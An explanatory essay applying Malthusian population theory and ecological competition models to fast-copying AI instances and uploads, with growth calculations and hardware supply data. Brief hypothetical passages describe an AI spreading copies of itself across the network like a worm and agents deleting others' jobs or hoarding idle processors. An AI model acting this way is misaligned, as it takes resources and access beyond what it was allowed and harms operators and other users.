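# Resource Competition Among Fast-Copying Digital Populations in Finite Environments

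## The claim and the premises it rests on

Digital minds and AI systems are software, and a computer can copy software far faster than anyone can build the chips and power stations the copies need. Several writers have inferred that populations of such minds would end up competing for hardware and energy, even if every member wished the others well. They draw heavily on eighteenth-century writing on human population. How far their reasoning holds for software depends on a few premises, one of which is much weaker than the rest.

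Suppose two friendly populations of software minds share a data centre with enough chips and power to run 1,000 copies. One population designs vaccines and the other forecasts floods, and each copies itself whenever another copy would do some good. At first there is room for both. But there is nearly always another compound worth testing and another river worth watching, so both populations grow until the data centre is full. After that, a new vaccine designer can run only if a flood forecaster stops or everyone runs more slowly. The populations now compete, though they are as friendly as before. Must populations like these end up competing, or can something prevent it?

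A replicator is anything that copies itself, or that someone else copies, where each copy can be the source of further copies. Bacteria are replicators, and so is an AI model whose owner runs it on more and more machines. An input is whatever a replicator needs to run or multiply: computing hardware, energy, matter, space, or the money to buy them. A population's resource base is the total supply of inputs available to it at a given time. The subsistence level is the smallest flow of inputs that lets one copy keep running and maintain itself.

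Two sorts of software mind come up repeatedly. An upload is a software emulation of a particular human brain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how one might be made: a very fine scan of the brain, a map of its neurons and their connections, and a computer that runs the result. The technology is hypothetical. An AI instance is one running copy of an AI model, and these already exist in large numbers. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran at the same time on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. All the copies descended from one original form a lineage. (Lo and Zhao use both words a little differently. Their instance is a fixed quantity of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several instances,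 and their lineages are groups of instances that share a heritable policy.)

### The argument in six steps

1. Every running copy needs inputs.
2. The resource base is finite, or it grows slowly.
3. Copies can multiply faster than the resource base grows.
4. Nothing except a shortage of inputs stops the copying.
5. So inputs per copy fall until the typical copy lives at the subsistence level.
6. At that point one copy's gain is another's loss.

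The first four are premises, and the last two are meant to follow from them.

Copies physically need inputs to run, because computation takes hardware and electricity. How much computation each copy needs is very uncertain. Kaj Sotala, drawing on a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, gives 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second as the likely requirement for an upload. At the low end, a data centre capable of 10^21 operations per second could run a thousand uploads. At the high end, one upload would need ten thousand such data centres. This uncertainty does not affect the argument, which requires only that the figure be above zero.

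The premise that supply grows slowly rests on both physical and industrial limits. A planet has only so much matter and sunlight, but the time needed to build chip factories and power stations limits supply long before those run out. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out, however, that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly so long as its economic output pays for the manufacturing. They still expect the number of digital minds to grow exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint binds. There may also be spare hardware at the start. *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes a "computing overhang", a large stock of cheap hardware that already exists when the software for general intelligence arrives. Copies could spread across it, which would delay scarcity, though fast copying would use it up quickly.

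The premise most worth questioning is that nothing else stops the copying. It depends on what the minds want, what their owners will pay for and what the law allows, and no physical fact guarantees it. If the vaccine designers and the flood forecasters agreed to stop at 400 copies each, the data centre would hold 800 copies with enough inputs for 1,000. Each copy would have a quarter more than it needs for bare upkeep, and the last two steps of the argument would not follow.

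Good intentions alone do not amount to such an agreement. A population that copies itself whenever a copy would do some good will make more copies when there is more good to do. Firms copying minds for profit would stop at a different point, which may be no better. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if firms keep producing minds until the minds' wages only cover their cost, wages could fall towards machine subsistence as natural resources become the limiting factor. The economist Robin Hanson had already explored this possibility in a 1994 essay.

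The final step, that one copy's gain is another's loss, holds only while the resource base stays the same size. A copy that designs a better solar panel may leave more for everyone. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, thinks digital people could make the raw materials, manufacturing and energy behind computers much cheaper. The two populations in the data centre are dividing a fixed quantity over a week, but that quantity may grow over a decade. Whether the growth helps depends on whether they fill the new capacity as fast as it arrives.

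None of the six steps requires AI systems to be hostile or to want to reproduce. AI systems replicate through deployment, as Lo and Zhao note, and those whose behaviour supports more replication can become more common without intending to. It is enough for the argument that a company starts another thousand instances because customers are waiting. "Competition" need not imply ill will, since ecologists apply the word to organisms that merely use up the same food.

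### Malthus, Butler and the Extropians

The core of the argument comes from *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) by the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus, which compares the growth of population with the growth of food. The population of the United States, where food was plentiful, had doubled in twenty-five years, and Malthus took this as the rate for any unchecked population. He assumed that Britain could increase its annual food production every twenty-five years by an amount equal to what it then produced, which he considered far too generous. If Britain began with 7 million people and just enough food for them, its population would reach 112 million after a century, but its food would support only 35 million, leaving 77 million with nothing to live on.

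Malthus expected something to hold the numbers down before those 77 million people could exist. Among plants and animals, the check comes after they reproduce, when the surplus offspring run out of room and food. People can foresee the shortage, and some put off marriage because they doubt they could support a family. Malthus called deaths from want and disease the positive check and this kind of foresight the preventive check. He doubted that foresight could limit the population without a good deal of misery or vice.

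Malthus also described how population pressure would work from year to year. Food that had supported seven million people must now feed seven and a half or eight million. Labourers become plentiful, so wages fall while food prices rise, and people find it harder to marry and bring up children. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to clear new land, the food supply catches up, families grow again, and the cycle repeats. On this account, a population at the limit keeps fluctuating around the subsistence level. A later edition of the *Essay* borrows a simpler example from Benjamin Franklin, in which one kind of plant, such as fennel, might gradually cover an earth bare of other plants, limited only by crowding, which involves no hostility between the plants.

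Malthus's forecast failed for humans, which is a reason to distrust a revival of it. The historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but argues that the premises were wrong. Farming societies grew so slowly that plagues, invasions and new techniques tended to arrive before the population reached its ceiling. Later, as societies became richer and better educated, their birth rates fell. World population should peak this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough to feed that many.

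Only part of this carries over to digital minds. Slow growth protected farmers, but it will not protect a population that can double within hours. The fall in human birth rates is a more useful precedent, since people had the means to multiply and chose not to. Rejecting the argument as it applies to digital minds requires a comparable reason why they, or whoever makes them, would stop early. Rising wealth lowered human birth rates, but it may not have the same effect on digital minds, because children take years to raise and a copied program needs no upbringing.

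Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, supplied the idea that machines might be a population. Butler proposed that people were creating their own successors, which would be free of jealousy and avarice. These machines would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their young until they developed reproductive organs of their own. Lo and Zhao start from this passage, and today's AI models do multiply in roughly the way Butler described, through the work of people who find them useful. Butler left out scarcity, since his machines have all they need from their human attendants. Although he imagined the machines without evil passions, his letter ends by demanding that every one of them be destroyed.

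The two lines of thought meet in a September 2000 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. J. R. Molloy had suggested that developers could make millions of copies of an AI, let them compete for the right to reproduce, and delete any that showed signs of unfriendliness. Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that cooperation emerges among agents that meet repeatedly, recognise one another and benefit from dealing with each other, and that a far superior AI would gain nothing measurable from dealing with humans.

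Three weeks later Leitl added the point about speed. Leitl argued that an AI loose on the network would spread altered copies of itself, and because copying is much faster than adding new machines, even with nanotechnology, the result would be "instant resource scarcity and hence competition for limited resources". Samantha Atkins, who had doubted that ideas like survival of the fittest would apply to such beings, now conceded that machines gather energy and matter at the pace of the physical world while AIs replicate at the pace of computers. Atkins asked whether a more cooperative pattern was possible, or whether AIs would only ever cooperate as one group against others. Molloy objected that Leitl couldn't know what AIs would do.

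Molloy fairly objects to the premise about behaviour, since Leitl had simply assumed an AI that copies itself across the network like a worm. The objection does not affect the claim about speed, which Atkins was right to concede. Leitl then defended a broader claim, that Darwinian evolution needs only imperfect replication and limited resources, whatever the replicators are made of. The six steps require less than this. A population of identical copies would still run out of hardware, even though it would have no variation for selection to work on. The shared data centre starts with two different lineages, so the one that copies more readily would take up a growing share even if copying were flawless.

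### How copying software differs from having children

Bostrom and Yudkowsky list several features of human reproduction that limit population growth even when food is plentiful, and that machines need not share. A child combines the genes of two parents, spends nine months in the womb and takes another fifteen to twenty years to grow up. It inherits none of the skills and knowledge its parents have acquired. A copied AI is "born completely mature" and can begin copying itself at once. They estimate that a population of AIs could double in minutes or hours if hardware were no obstacle.

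Designing and training a new kind of mind takes longer than copying one. Lo and Zhao put one cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. But the developer pays for the training only once, and every later copy already has the skills. Shulman and Bostrom note that when an operator deletes a digital mind, a copy of the newest edition can immediately take over the same hardware, so the minds in a full data centre may turn over rapidly without increasing in number.

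Digital copies, unlike children, can also be exact. Children of parents who wanted a large family may want small ones, which can slow population growth over generations. An exact copy starts with the same wishes as its original, including any wish for more copies. Whether two exact copies are two persons or one person running twice doesn't change how much electricity they use. The question is unsettled, though, and the answer could affect how readily one copy gives up resources to the other.

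Operators can pause a digital mind or change its speed, which complicates the idea of subsistence. Unlike a starving animal, a paused program can resume later and needs only storage in the meantime. Karnofsky imagines temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly on little hardware. That makes scarcity less lethal than it was for Malthus's labourers, but it doesn't otherwise stretch the inputs, since running everyone at half speed just gives each mind half as much. Changing speed can also increase demand. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience about 17 minutes every second, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from extra speed to be close to proportional to the hardware used, at least at first. So a mind with no interest in copies could still use a thousand times its present share.

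Bostrom and Yudkowsky combine several of these differences in a thought experiment. In a population of uploads with complete freedom to reproduce, one wants as large a clan as possible. It copies itself as fast as it can, and its copies do the same because they share its wish. Soon, members of the clan cannot pay for the electricity, processing and storage that keep them alive. A welfare system might support them, but resources will still run out if the clan grows faster than the economy. The other uploads may be moderate, but that does not help much because one enthusiast is enough to cause the problem. Eventually, either uploads die or their ability to reproduce is curtailed. These outcomes resemble Malthus's two checks, but the clan lacks the foresight he credited to prospective parents, and any limit short of death would have to come from someone else.

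## How copying outruns a finite or slowly growing supply

Whether a clan like that runs out of electricity depends on two growth rates, its own and that of the supply it draws on. Suppose the population starts with N₀ copies and grows at a steady rate r, so that after a time t it has N₀e^(rt) members. Its inputs start at R₀, grow at a steady rate g and reach R₀e^(gt). Dividing the inputs by the population gives the inputs per copy:

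R/N = (R₀/N₀) × e^(−(r − g)t)

Whenever r is larger than g, this share shrinks towards zero, even if the supply is growing quickly, because only the difference between the two rates matters. If each copy starts with k times the subsistence level, its share falls to that level after a time of ln(k)/(r − g), provided nothing stops the copying first.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware and money behind AI, supplies a current value for g. In October 2026 it found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. It had earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, but that average includes an exceptional surge in 2023. If additions keep doubling every nine months, total capacity will eventually double at that pace too.

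If the copies double every month and start with 1,000 times what they need for subsistence, the growth rates are r = 0.693 and g = 0.077 per month. Inputs per copy then halve about every 1.13 months and reach subsistence after 11.2 months, when the supply has grown 2.4-fold and the population about 2,400-fold. With the older seven-month doubling time for the supply, inputs per copy would reach subsistence after 11.6 months. Even copies that began with a million times subsistence would reach it in under two years.

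The speed of copying matters far more. With supply doubling every nine months and the same thousandfold start, the results are:

| Copies double every | Inputs per copy halve every | Copies reach subsistence after |
|---|---|---|
| hour | hour | 10 hours |
| month | 1.13 months | 11.2 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 3.7 years |
| 6 months | 18 months | 15 years |
| 8 months | 6 years | 60 years |
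| 9 months or longer | never | never |

How soon chips run short depends on how fast owners actually add copies, not just on how fast they could. If owners add copies only a little faster than they add chips, a shortage takes decades to develop, and if they add them no faster, it never develops.

Some present-day uses of AI grow about as fast as the worked example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that coding-agent use among OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, doubled roughly every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the agents' total running time, which is closer to a head count. That total was below the researchers' working time before June 2026, and by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. One group of users can keep this up for a while by taking capacity from other uses, but a use that began with a thousandth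 of the world's capacity and doubled monthly would fill all of it in the same 11.2 months.

### What holds back the supply

Doubling every nine months is very fast for a manufacturing industry. This growth depends on a few specialised firms, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for etching the chips.

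Relieving one shortage has tended to expose another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging lines, memory became the constraint. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected memory to stay short through 2027 and the most advanced processor wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. By October the outlook for memory was worse. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, thinks the shortage could persist through 2030. SK Hynix has some interest in predicting scarcity because it sells memory, but its customers seem to believe the forecast, since they have signed long-term agreements for more than half of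 its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

Processor wafers have been a less strict limit. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, even if total capacity didn't grow.

Electricity supply is also slow to expand, since new transmission lines and grid connections can take years, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, forecast that annual additions of data-centre power in the United States will rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 gigawatts by 2030, and that well over half of new centres will generate their own power from 2028 because the grid cannot expand fast enough. This limit may be easier to overcome than the one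 on chips. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, points out that electricity costs little compared with the hardware it powers, so operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days.

Money may be harder to expand. AI companies and their suppliers already invest close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI judges that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Prices indicate that demand exceeds supply. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) found that the rental price of AI chips was rising in March 2026, even for models almost two generations old. The shortage could still end if demand fell. By October, SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If it does, chips may become plentiful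 because customers have stopped paying for more copies, and the premise that only scarcity stops the copying would be wrong.

### Approaching the ceiling, and passing it

The testing firm Artificial Analysis now measures how many AI agents a computer system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, for each megawatt of power. Multiplying that figure by the megawatts available gives something close to a carrying capacity, the largest population that the resource base can keep at subsistence level. The exponential formula contains no such ceiling. The logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838, adds one:

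dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of copies, dN/dt is the number gained per unit of time, r is the population's growth rate with unlimited inputs, and K is the carrying capacity. The bracket is the fraction of capacity still free. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. If N exceeds K, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

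Suppose the data centre with room for 1,000 copies starts with 10, which would double every month if inputs were unlimited. It holds 500 copies after 6.6 months and 900 after 9.8, and then fills more and more slowly. The equation doesn't specify what slows the growth. Rising prices could deter owners from starting new copies, or deletions could cancel out the additions.

If the data centre keeps expanding, so that K grows at rate g, the equation implies that the population settles at a constant fraction of capacity, 1 − g/r. For copies that double monthly on a supply that doubles every nine months, the fraction is 8/9, which leaves each copy with 12.5% more than subsistence. For copies that double hourly on the same supply, the margin is about 0.015%. A growing supply therefore supports more and more copies, but leaves each one little more than subsistence if they can multiply much faster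 than it grows.

The equation also assumes that growth responds to crowding immediately, but an owner may not learn that a data centre is full until the next usage report. Suppose it holds 800 copies at noon, the copies double every hour, and the report arrives three hours late. By three o'clock there are 6,400 copies, and each has less than a sixth of what it needs.

In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson built such a delay into the logistic equation by making growth depend on how crowded the population was a time τ earlier:

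dN/dt = rN(t) × (1 − N(t − τ)/K)

The outcome depends on the product rτ. Below about 0.37, the population approaches K smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots, falls back and settles after a few swings. Above 1.57, it keeps rising and crashing. For copies that double monthly, the swings become permanent if the delay exceeds about ten weeks. For copies that double hourly, a delay of two hours and twenty minutes is enough. Fast copying thus makes a population hard to control even for an owner who intends to stop at the limit, because the faster the copies double, the sooner the owner needs the information.

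Overshoot does the most damage when the surplus population lives on a reserve that it cannot quickly replace. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where a thick mat of slow-growing lichen had built up. By 1963 there were about 6,000 reindeer, and they had eaten most of the lichen. After a severe winter, only 42 remained in 1966. Pausing surplus digital copies would avoid some of this damage. But copies could also multiply on a reserve, such as borrowed money or hardware on a short lease. When the reserve ran out, their owner might lose even the machines that a smaller population could have paid for.

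### Expansion and the limits of physics

A population could delay reaching its resource limit by spreading into space, but it cannot spread faster than light. If it expands in every direction at speed v, then after time t it has reached a sphere of volume (4/3)π(vt)³. The sphere's fractional growth rate is 3/t. Because v cancels out, faster ships make the sphere larger but don't raise its percentage growth. The rate is 3% a year after 100 years, 2% after 150 and 0.3% after 1,000.

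A reader's comment on the blog post *Ems Like Alters?* draws the Malthusian conclusion that resources grow at best as t³, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Whatever colonists find at the frontier, average inputs per copy across the whole sphere are proportional to t³e^(−rt), where r is the population's growth rate. This quantity rises until t = 3/r and then falls. The peak comes after 150 years for a population growing at 2% a year, and after little more than four months for one that doubles monthly. Growth as t³ is also an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that matter is spread evenly, whereas the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away. The galaxy is also a fairly thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the reachable matter grows more nearly as t².

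Karnofsky's 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* applies similar reasoning to the human economy. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply the economy by about 10^70. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and travellers at the speed of light could cross only part of it in that time. So each atom would have to support an economy at least as large as today's world economy. Even growth at a rate people now consider normal must therefore slow in less time than farming has existed.

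Better computers could do more with each atom and joule, but physics limits this too. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If an upload needs 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second (Sotala's range) and each operation erases one bit, the minimum power is between 0.003 watts and 29 kilowatts. The upper figure is about what 24 American households use.

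Today's hardware is far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, uses about a hundred million times the Landauer minimum on each 8-bit operation, although the true gap is smaller because such an operation erases many bits. Epoch AI says the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years, which is closer to 29% a year. At these rates, even the hundred-million-fold gap would close within 55 to 75 years. Engineers might then go further by cooling the machines or by building reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so escape Landauer's limit in principle.

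They would still face a limit on speed. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, even if the computer uses all its mass as energy. Nobody knows how to build anything like it. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every month, they would fill such a machine in seven to nine years, and one with the mass of the Earth about seven years later.

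### Efficiency, ideas and slower lives

Better chips and software reduce what each copy needs, which raises the carrying capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Using the 4.6-fold figure in the worked example delays subsistence by only one month, from 11.2 months to 12.2.

Better algorithms also do little to delay the point at which the copies reach subsistence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The computation needed to run a finished model may fall at a different rate. But even if it fell as quickly, on top of the 4.6-fold growth, the copies would reach subsistence in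 about 14 months. The combined improvement would have to be 4,096-fold every year to keep up with monthly doubling.

AI might speed up its own improvement until technology advances as fast as digital populations can copy themselves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without additional researchers or training hardware, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, and they think it is rising, so they do not rule out such an acceleration soon. However, the acceleration would improve software much more directly than it would build chip factories, and more efficient programs can be copied at least as fast.

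There is also evidence that users quickly take up spare computing power when they have a use for it. Ostrovsky observes that running a model of a given ability takes less and less energy, but that larger models and rising demand outweigh this reduction. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure computing environments. The following week, the chips allocated to those models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This example involves one company reallocating chips among research jobs, not digital minds that need computing power to live.

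A different objection is that value need not take up matter. A better song or a shorter proof can improve life without using more atoms, so an economy might go on growing after its physical inputs have stopped growing. This is a reasonable reply to Karnofsky's calculation, which treats economic growth as though the number of atoms limited it. Such growth would not make room for more copies, but it would change what poverty meant for them. A million copies can share one song with almost no extra resources, so a population with barely enough computing power to keep running might still have an enormous library but lack the processing time to enjoy it.

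Slowing the copies down has a similar effect to making them more efficient. If every copy runs at a thousandth of its former speed, a thousand times as many fit on the same hardware. In the worked example, the population fills the extra room in another 11.2 months. If the copies themselves decide when to copy, slowing them down can keep them from ever reaching the limit. Copies that double once in each month of their own experience, and run at a twelfth of normal speed, double once a calendar year, so a supply that doubles every nine months would outpace them indefinitely. But this works only if someone else keeps building chips at the old speed, and if no faster lineage takes the new hardware first.

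If copies are stored instead of run, the scarce resource is storage rather than processors. A single file can represent any number of exact duplicates, so storage fills up only as copies acquire memories of their own. Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can hold about 10^31 bits. If each archived copy had one gigabyte of unique memories, an archive that doubled every month would exceed that limit in under six years.

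## What competition means when nobody is hostile

In the last step of the argument, one copy's gain becomes another's loss. People usually call this competition, but the word covers several relationships. *The Meanings of Competition* (Birch, 1957) identifies four meanings in biology alone, the broadest of which is the same as natural selection. In the strict meaning, animals compete when they use the same scarce resource, or when they harm one another while seeking one that is not scarce. For digital populations, it helps to separate four relationships that have different causes and remedies.

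Exploitative competition occurs when one user leaves less of a shared resource for another simply by using it. *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* (Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst, 2016) gives the example of squirrels, where each nut one squirrel eats leaves one fewer for the others. Similarly, when an AI instance occupies a processor for an hour, another instance that needs it has to wait, even if neither has any information about the other.

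In interference competition, one user directly hinders another's access to an input. A squirrel interferes by guarding a productive tree, and an AI agent could interfere by deleting other agents' jobs or by reserving a hundred processors and leaving them idle. Interference can also be unintentional. Animals bump into each other while searching for food, and thousands of agents that keep resubmitting rejected requests could jam the program that assigns processors. Extra supply does less to relieve interference than it does to relieve exploitation. For example, if one large squirrel hoards most of the nuts, most of any extra nuts will also go into its hoard.

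Price competition occurs when buyers bid against each other for an input, or sellers undercut each other for customers. If two companies rent processors for their AI instances and one offers more, the rent may rise for both. A company with a fixed budget can then run fewer instances, even though neither company blocks the other. The higher rent may also persuade manufacturers to build more processors. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, quotes an 1883 argument by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand that merchants selling identical goods would cut their prices without limit, because whoever charges less gets all the customers. Two lineages that sell identical work would be in a similar position.

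Two parties' aims conflict when serving one better means serving the other worse. If one agent has instructions to publish a document and another has instructions to keep it secret, no amount of spare hardware will satisfy both. The vaccine designers and flood forecasters have compatible aims but need the same processors. Their competition is exploitative, and the six-step argument requires no other kind.

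### Harm without intention

Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932 published the standard equations for two competing populations. They extend the logistic equation by letting each population use up some of the other's room:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Let N₁ be the number of vaccine designers and N₂ the number of flood forecasters. Each population has its own growth rate r and carrying capacity K. α₁₂ is the room one forecaster takes up, measured in designers, and α₂₁ is the room one designer takes up, measured in forecasters.

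Suppose a forecaster now needs twice as much computing power as a designer. The data centre can hold 1,000 designers or 500 forecasters, so α₁₂ is 2 and α₂₁ is 0.5. With 600 designers and 100 forecasters, a fifth of the capacity is free, and both populations grow at a fifth of their maximum rates. If the forecasters add 50 copies, only a tenth of the capacity is free, and the designers' growth rate halves. The forecasters' attitude towards the designers has no effect on this result, because the equations contain only numbers of copies, growth rates and space requirements.

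The coefficients show how much one population harms another, but not how. *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function*, which reports an experiment on two single-celled species, suggests that the coefficients combine the effects of exploitation and interference. A biologist therefore cannot tell from a large coefficient whether one species eats the other's food or gets in its way.

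In the data centre, growth stops when the number of designers plus twice the number of forecasters reaches 1,000. Any mix that meets this condition can last indefinitely, such as 800 designers and 100 forecasters, or 200 designers and 400 forecasters. Competition limits both populations without eliminating either, because the model has no turnover. Once copies regularly stop and others take their places, one population can displace the other.

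### How one population displaces another

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause describes experiments with two species of the single-celled animal *Paramecium*. He put *P. caudatum* and the smaller *P. aurelia* in tubes of salt solution and gave them the same quantity of fresh bacteria to eat every day. Each day he removed a tenth of the liquid, then counted and destroyed the animals in it.

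In one series, *P. aurelia* grew to a total volume of 105 units when alone, and *P. caudatum* to 64. Together, both grew for five days, and at first, while bacteria were abundant, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better than it had alone. By the fifth day they had reached about 65 and 25 units and were eating all the food, so from then on one species could gain only if the other lost. Both lost a tenth of their volume every day, but *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it made up its own loss and took some of the food that *P. caudatum* needed to recover. *P. aurelia* eventually displaced *P. caudatum* completely, without attacking it.

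Hardin summarised the general principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations live in the same place in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. In the long run the second depositor has all the money.

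If the two accounts started equal, the favoured one would need about 70,000 years, or roughly 2,000 doublings, to become a thousand times larger. Software could go through as many doublings in twelve weeks if a data centre deleted half its copies every hour and let the rest refill it. By then, a lineage that copied itself half a percent faster than its rival would outnumber it a thousand to one.

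Hardin conceded that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. If two similar species persist together, a believer can always conclude that their needs differ in some unnoticed way. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in the same journal four months later, argued that there was little justification for the principle and that such a "trite maxim" could lead biologists to neglect important evidence. Unnoticed differences are a less serious problem for software, because an operator can record which processors, memory and power each lineage uses. Two lineages built for the same chips may also be closer to complete competitors than any two species.

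Even when one competitor is sure to lose, it may be hard to predict which. Hardin describes more than a decade of experiments in which Thomas Park and colleagues kept two species of flour beetle in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same one. The winner in Gause's experiments also depended on the conditions. The bacteria used as food produced waste that held back *P. caudatum*, which multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* when Gause's team fed them something else.

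### The winner can live on least

When a single input limits every competitor, the ability to persist on very little of it matters more than maximum growth rate. The ecologist David Tilman developed this idea into the R* rule. A population's R* (pronounced "R star") is the level of available input at which its growth balances its losses. At equal loss rates, the population with the lowest R* displaces the others.

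A common formula for how growth depends on the input is:

growth rate = μR/(K + R)

Here R is the amount of free input and μ is the maximum growth rate. K no longer means carrying capacity, but the amount of free input at which growth reaches half its maximum. If the population loses copies at a rate m, its numbers hold steady when μR/(K + R) = m. Solving for R gives:

R* = mK/(μ − m)

Suppose lineages A and B both lose copies at a rate of 0.5 per day. A copies itself quickly when many processors are free, but it needs large blocks of them, so it has μ = 1.0 and K = 10. B copies itself more slowly but fits into small gaps, so it has μ = 0.8 and K = 4. A's R* is 10 and B's is 6.7. Their net growth rates, after losses, are:

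| Free input | A's net growth per day | B's net growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.41 | +0.27 |
| 20 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.07 |
| 6.7 | −0.10 | 0 |

In a nearly empty data centre, A grows faster and may take most of the space. Once free input falls below 20 units, B grows faster. At 10 units, A can only replace its losses, but B is still growing, and B's new copies reduce the free input further. B stops growing at 6.7 units, and at that level A's population halves about every seven days. B displaces A without deleting or blocking any of its copies, because A's copies keep ending at the usual rate and too little free input remains for A to replace them.

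The result depends on loss rates as well as the software. If A's operator kept its copies running longer, so that A's loss rate fell to 0.3, its R* would be 4.3 and A would displace B. If both lineages lost copies at a rate of 0.7, A's R* would be 23.3 and B's 28, so A would again displace B, because fast copying is a bigger advantage when copies are short-lived.

Biologists have tested the rule fairly often. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75% of tests supported the rule's predictions. Of 25 studies of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae), 23 strongly supported it. However, Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, point out that most of the tests involved phytoplankton or certain grasslands, where experiments are practical. The evidence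 is strongest for simple organisms with a few measurable needs, which may be more like programs on a server than like complex animals.

Competing on speed alone can wipe out a population of software replicators. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) bred tiny language models, giving faster ones a better chance of becoming parents. A mutant that saved time by barely training its model took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

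### When competitors can coexist

Lakes and oceans contain many species of algae that seem to live on the same few nutrients, which ecologists call the paradox of the plankton. The proofs of exclusion rely on assumptions that often fail in nature, and some could also fail for digital populations.

Competitors can coexist if different inputs limit them. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 processors and 1,000 memory modules. Each copy of a simulation program needs two processors and one module, and each copy of an archive program needs one processor and two modules. Either program alone could run 500 copies, but together they can run 333 copies each. If simulation programs become too common, processors run short, which restricts their own growth more than that of the archive programs. According to *A resource-based game theoretical approach for the paradox of the plankton*, the general condition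 for stable coexistence in the Lotka–Volterra equations is that each population must limit itself more than it limits the other. The two programs still compete, since each runs 167 fewer copies than it could alone.

According to *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, two populations that need different things can coexist only if each consumes more of the input that limits it most and the environment supplies the inputs in suitable proportions. If each instead uses up more of what the other needs most, whichever arrives first may keep the other out.

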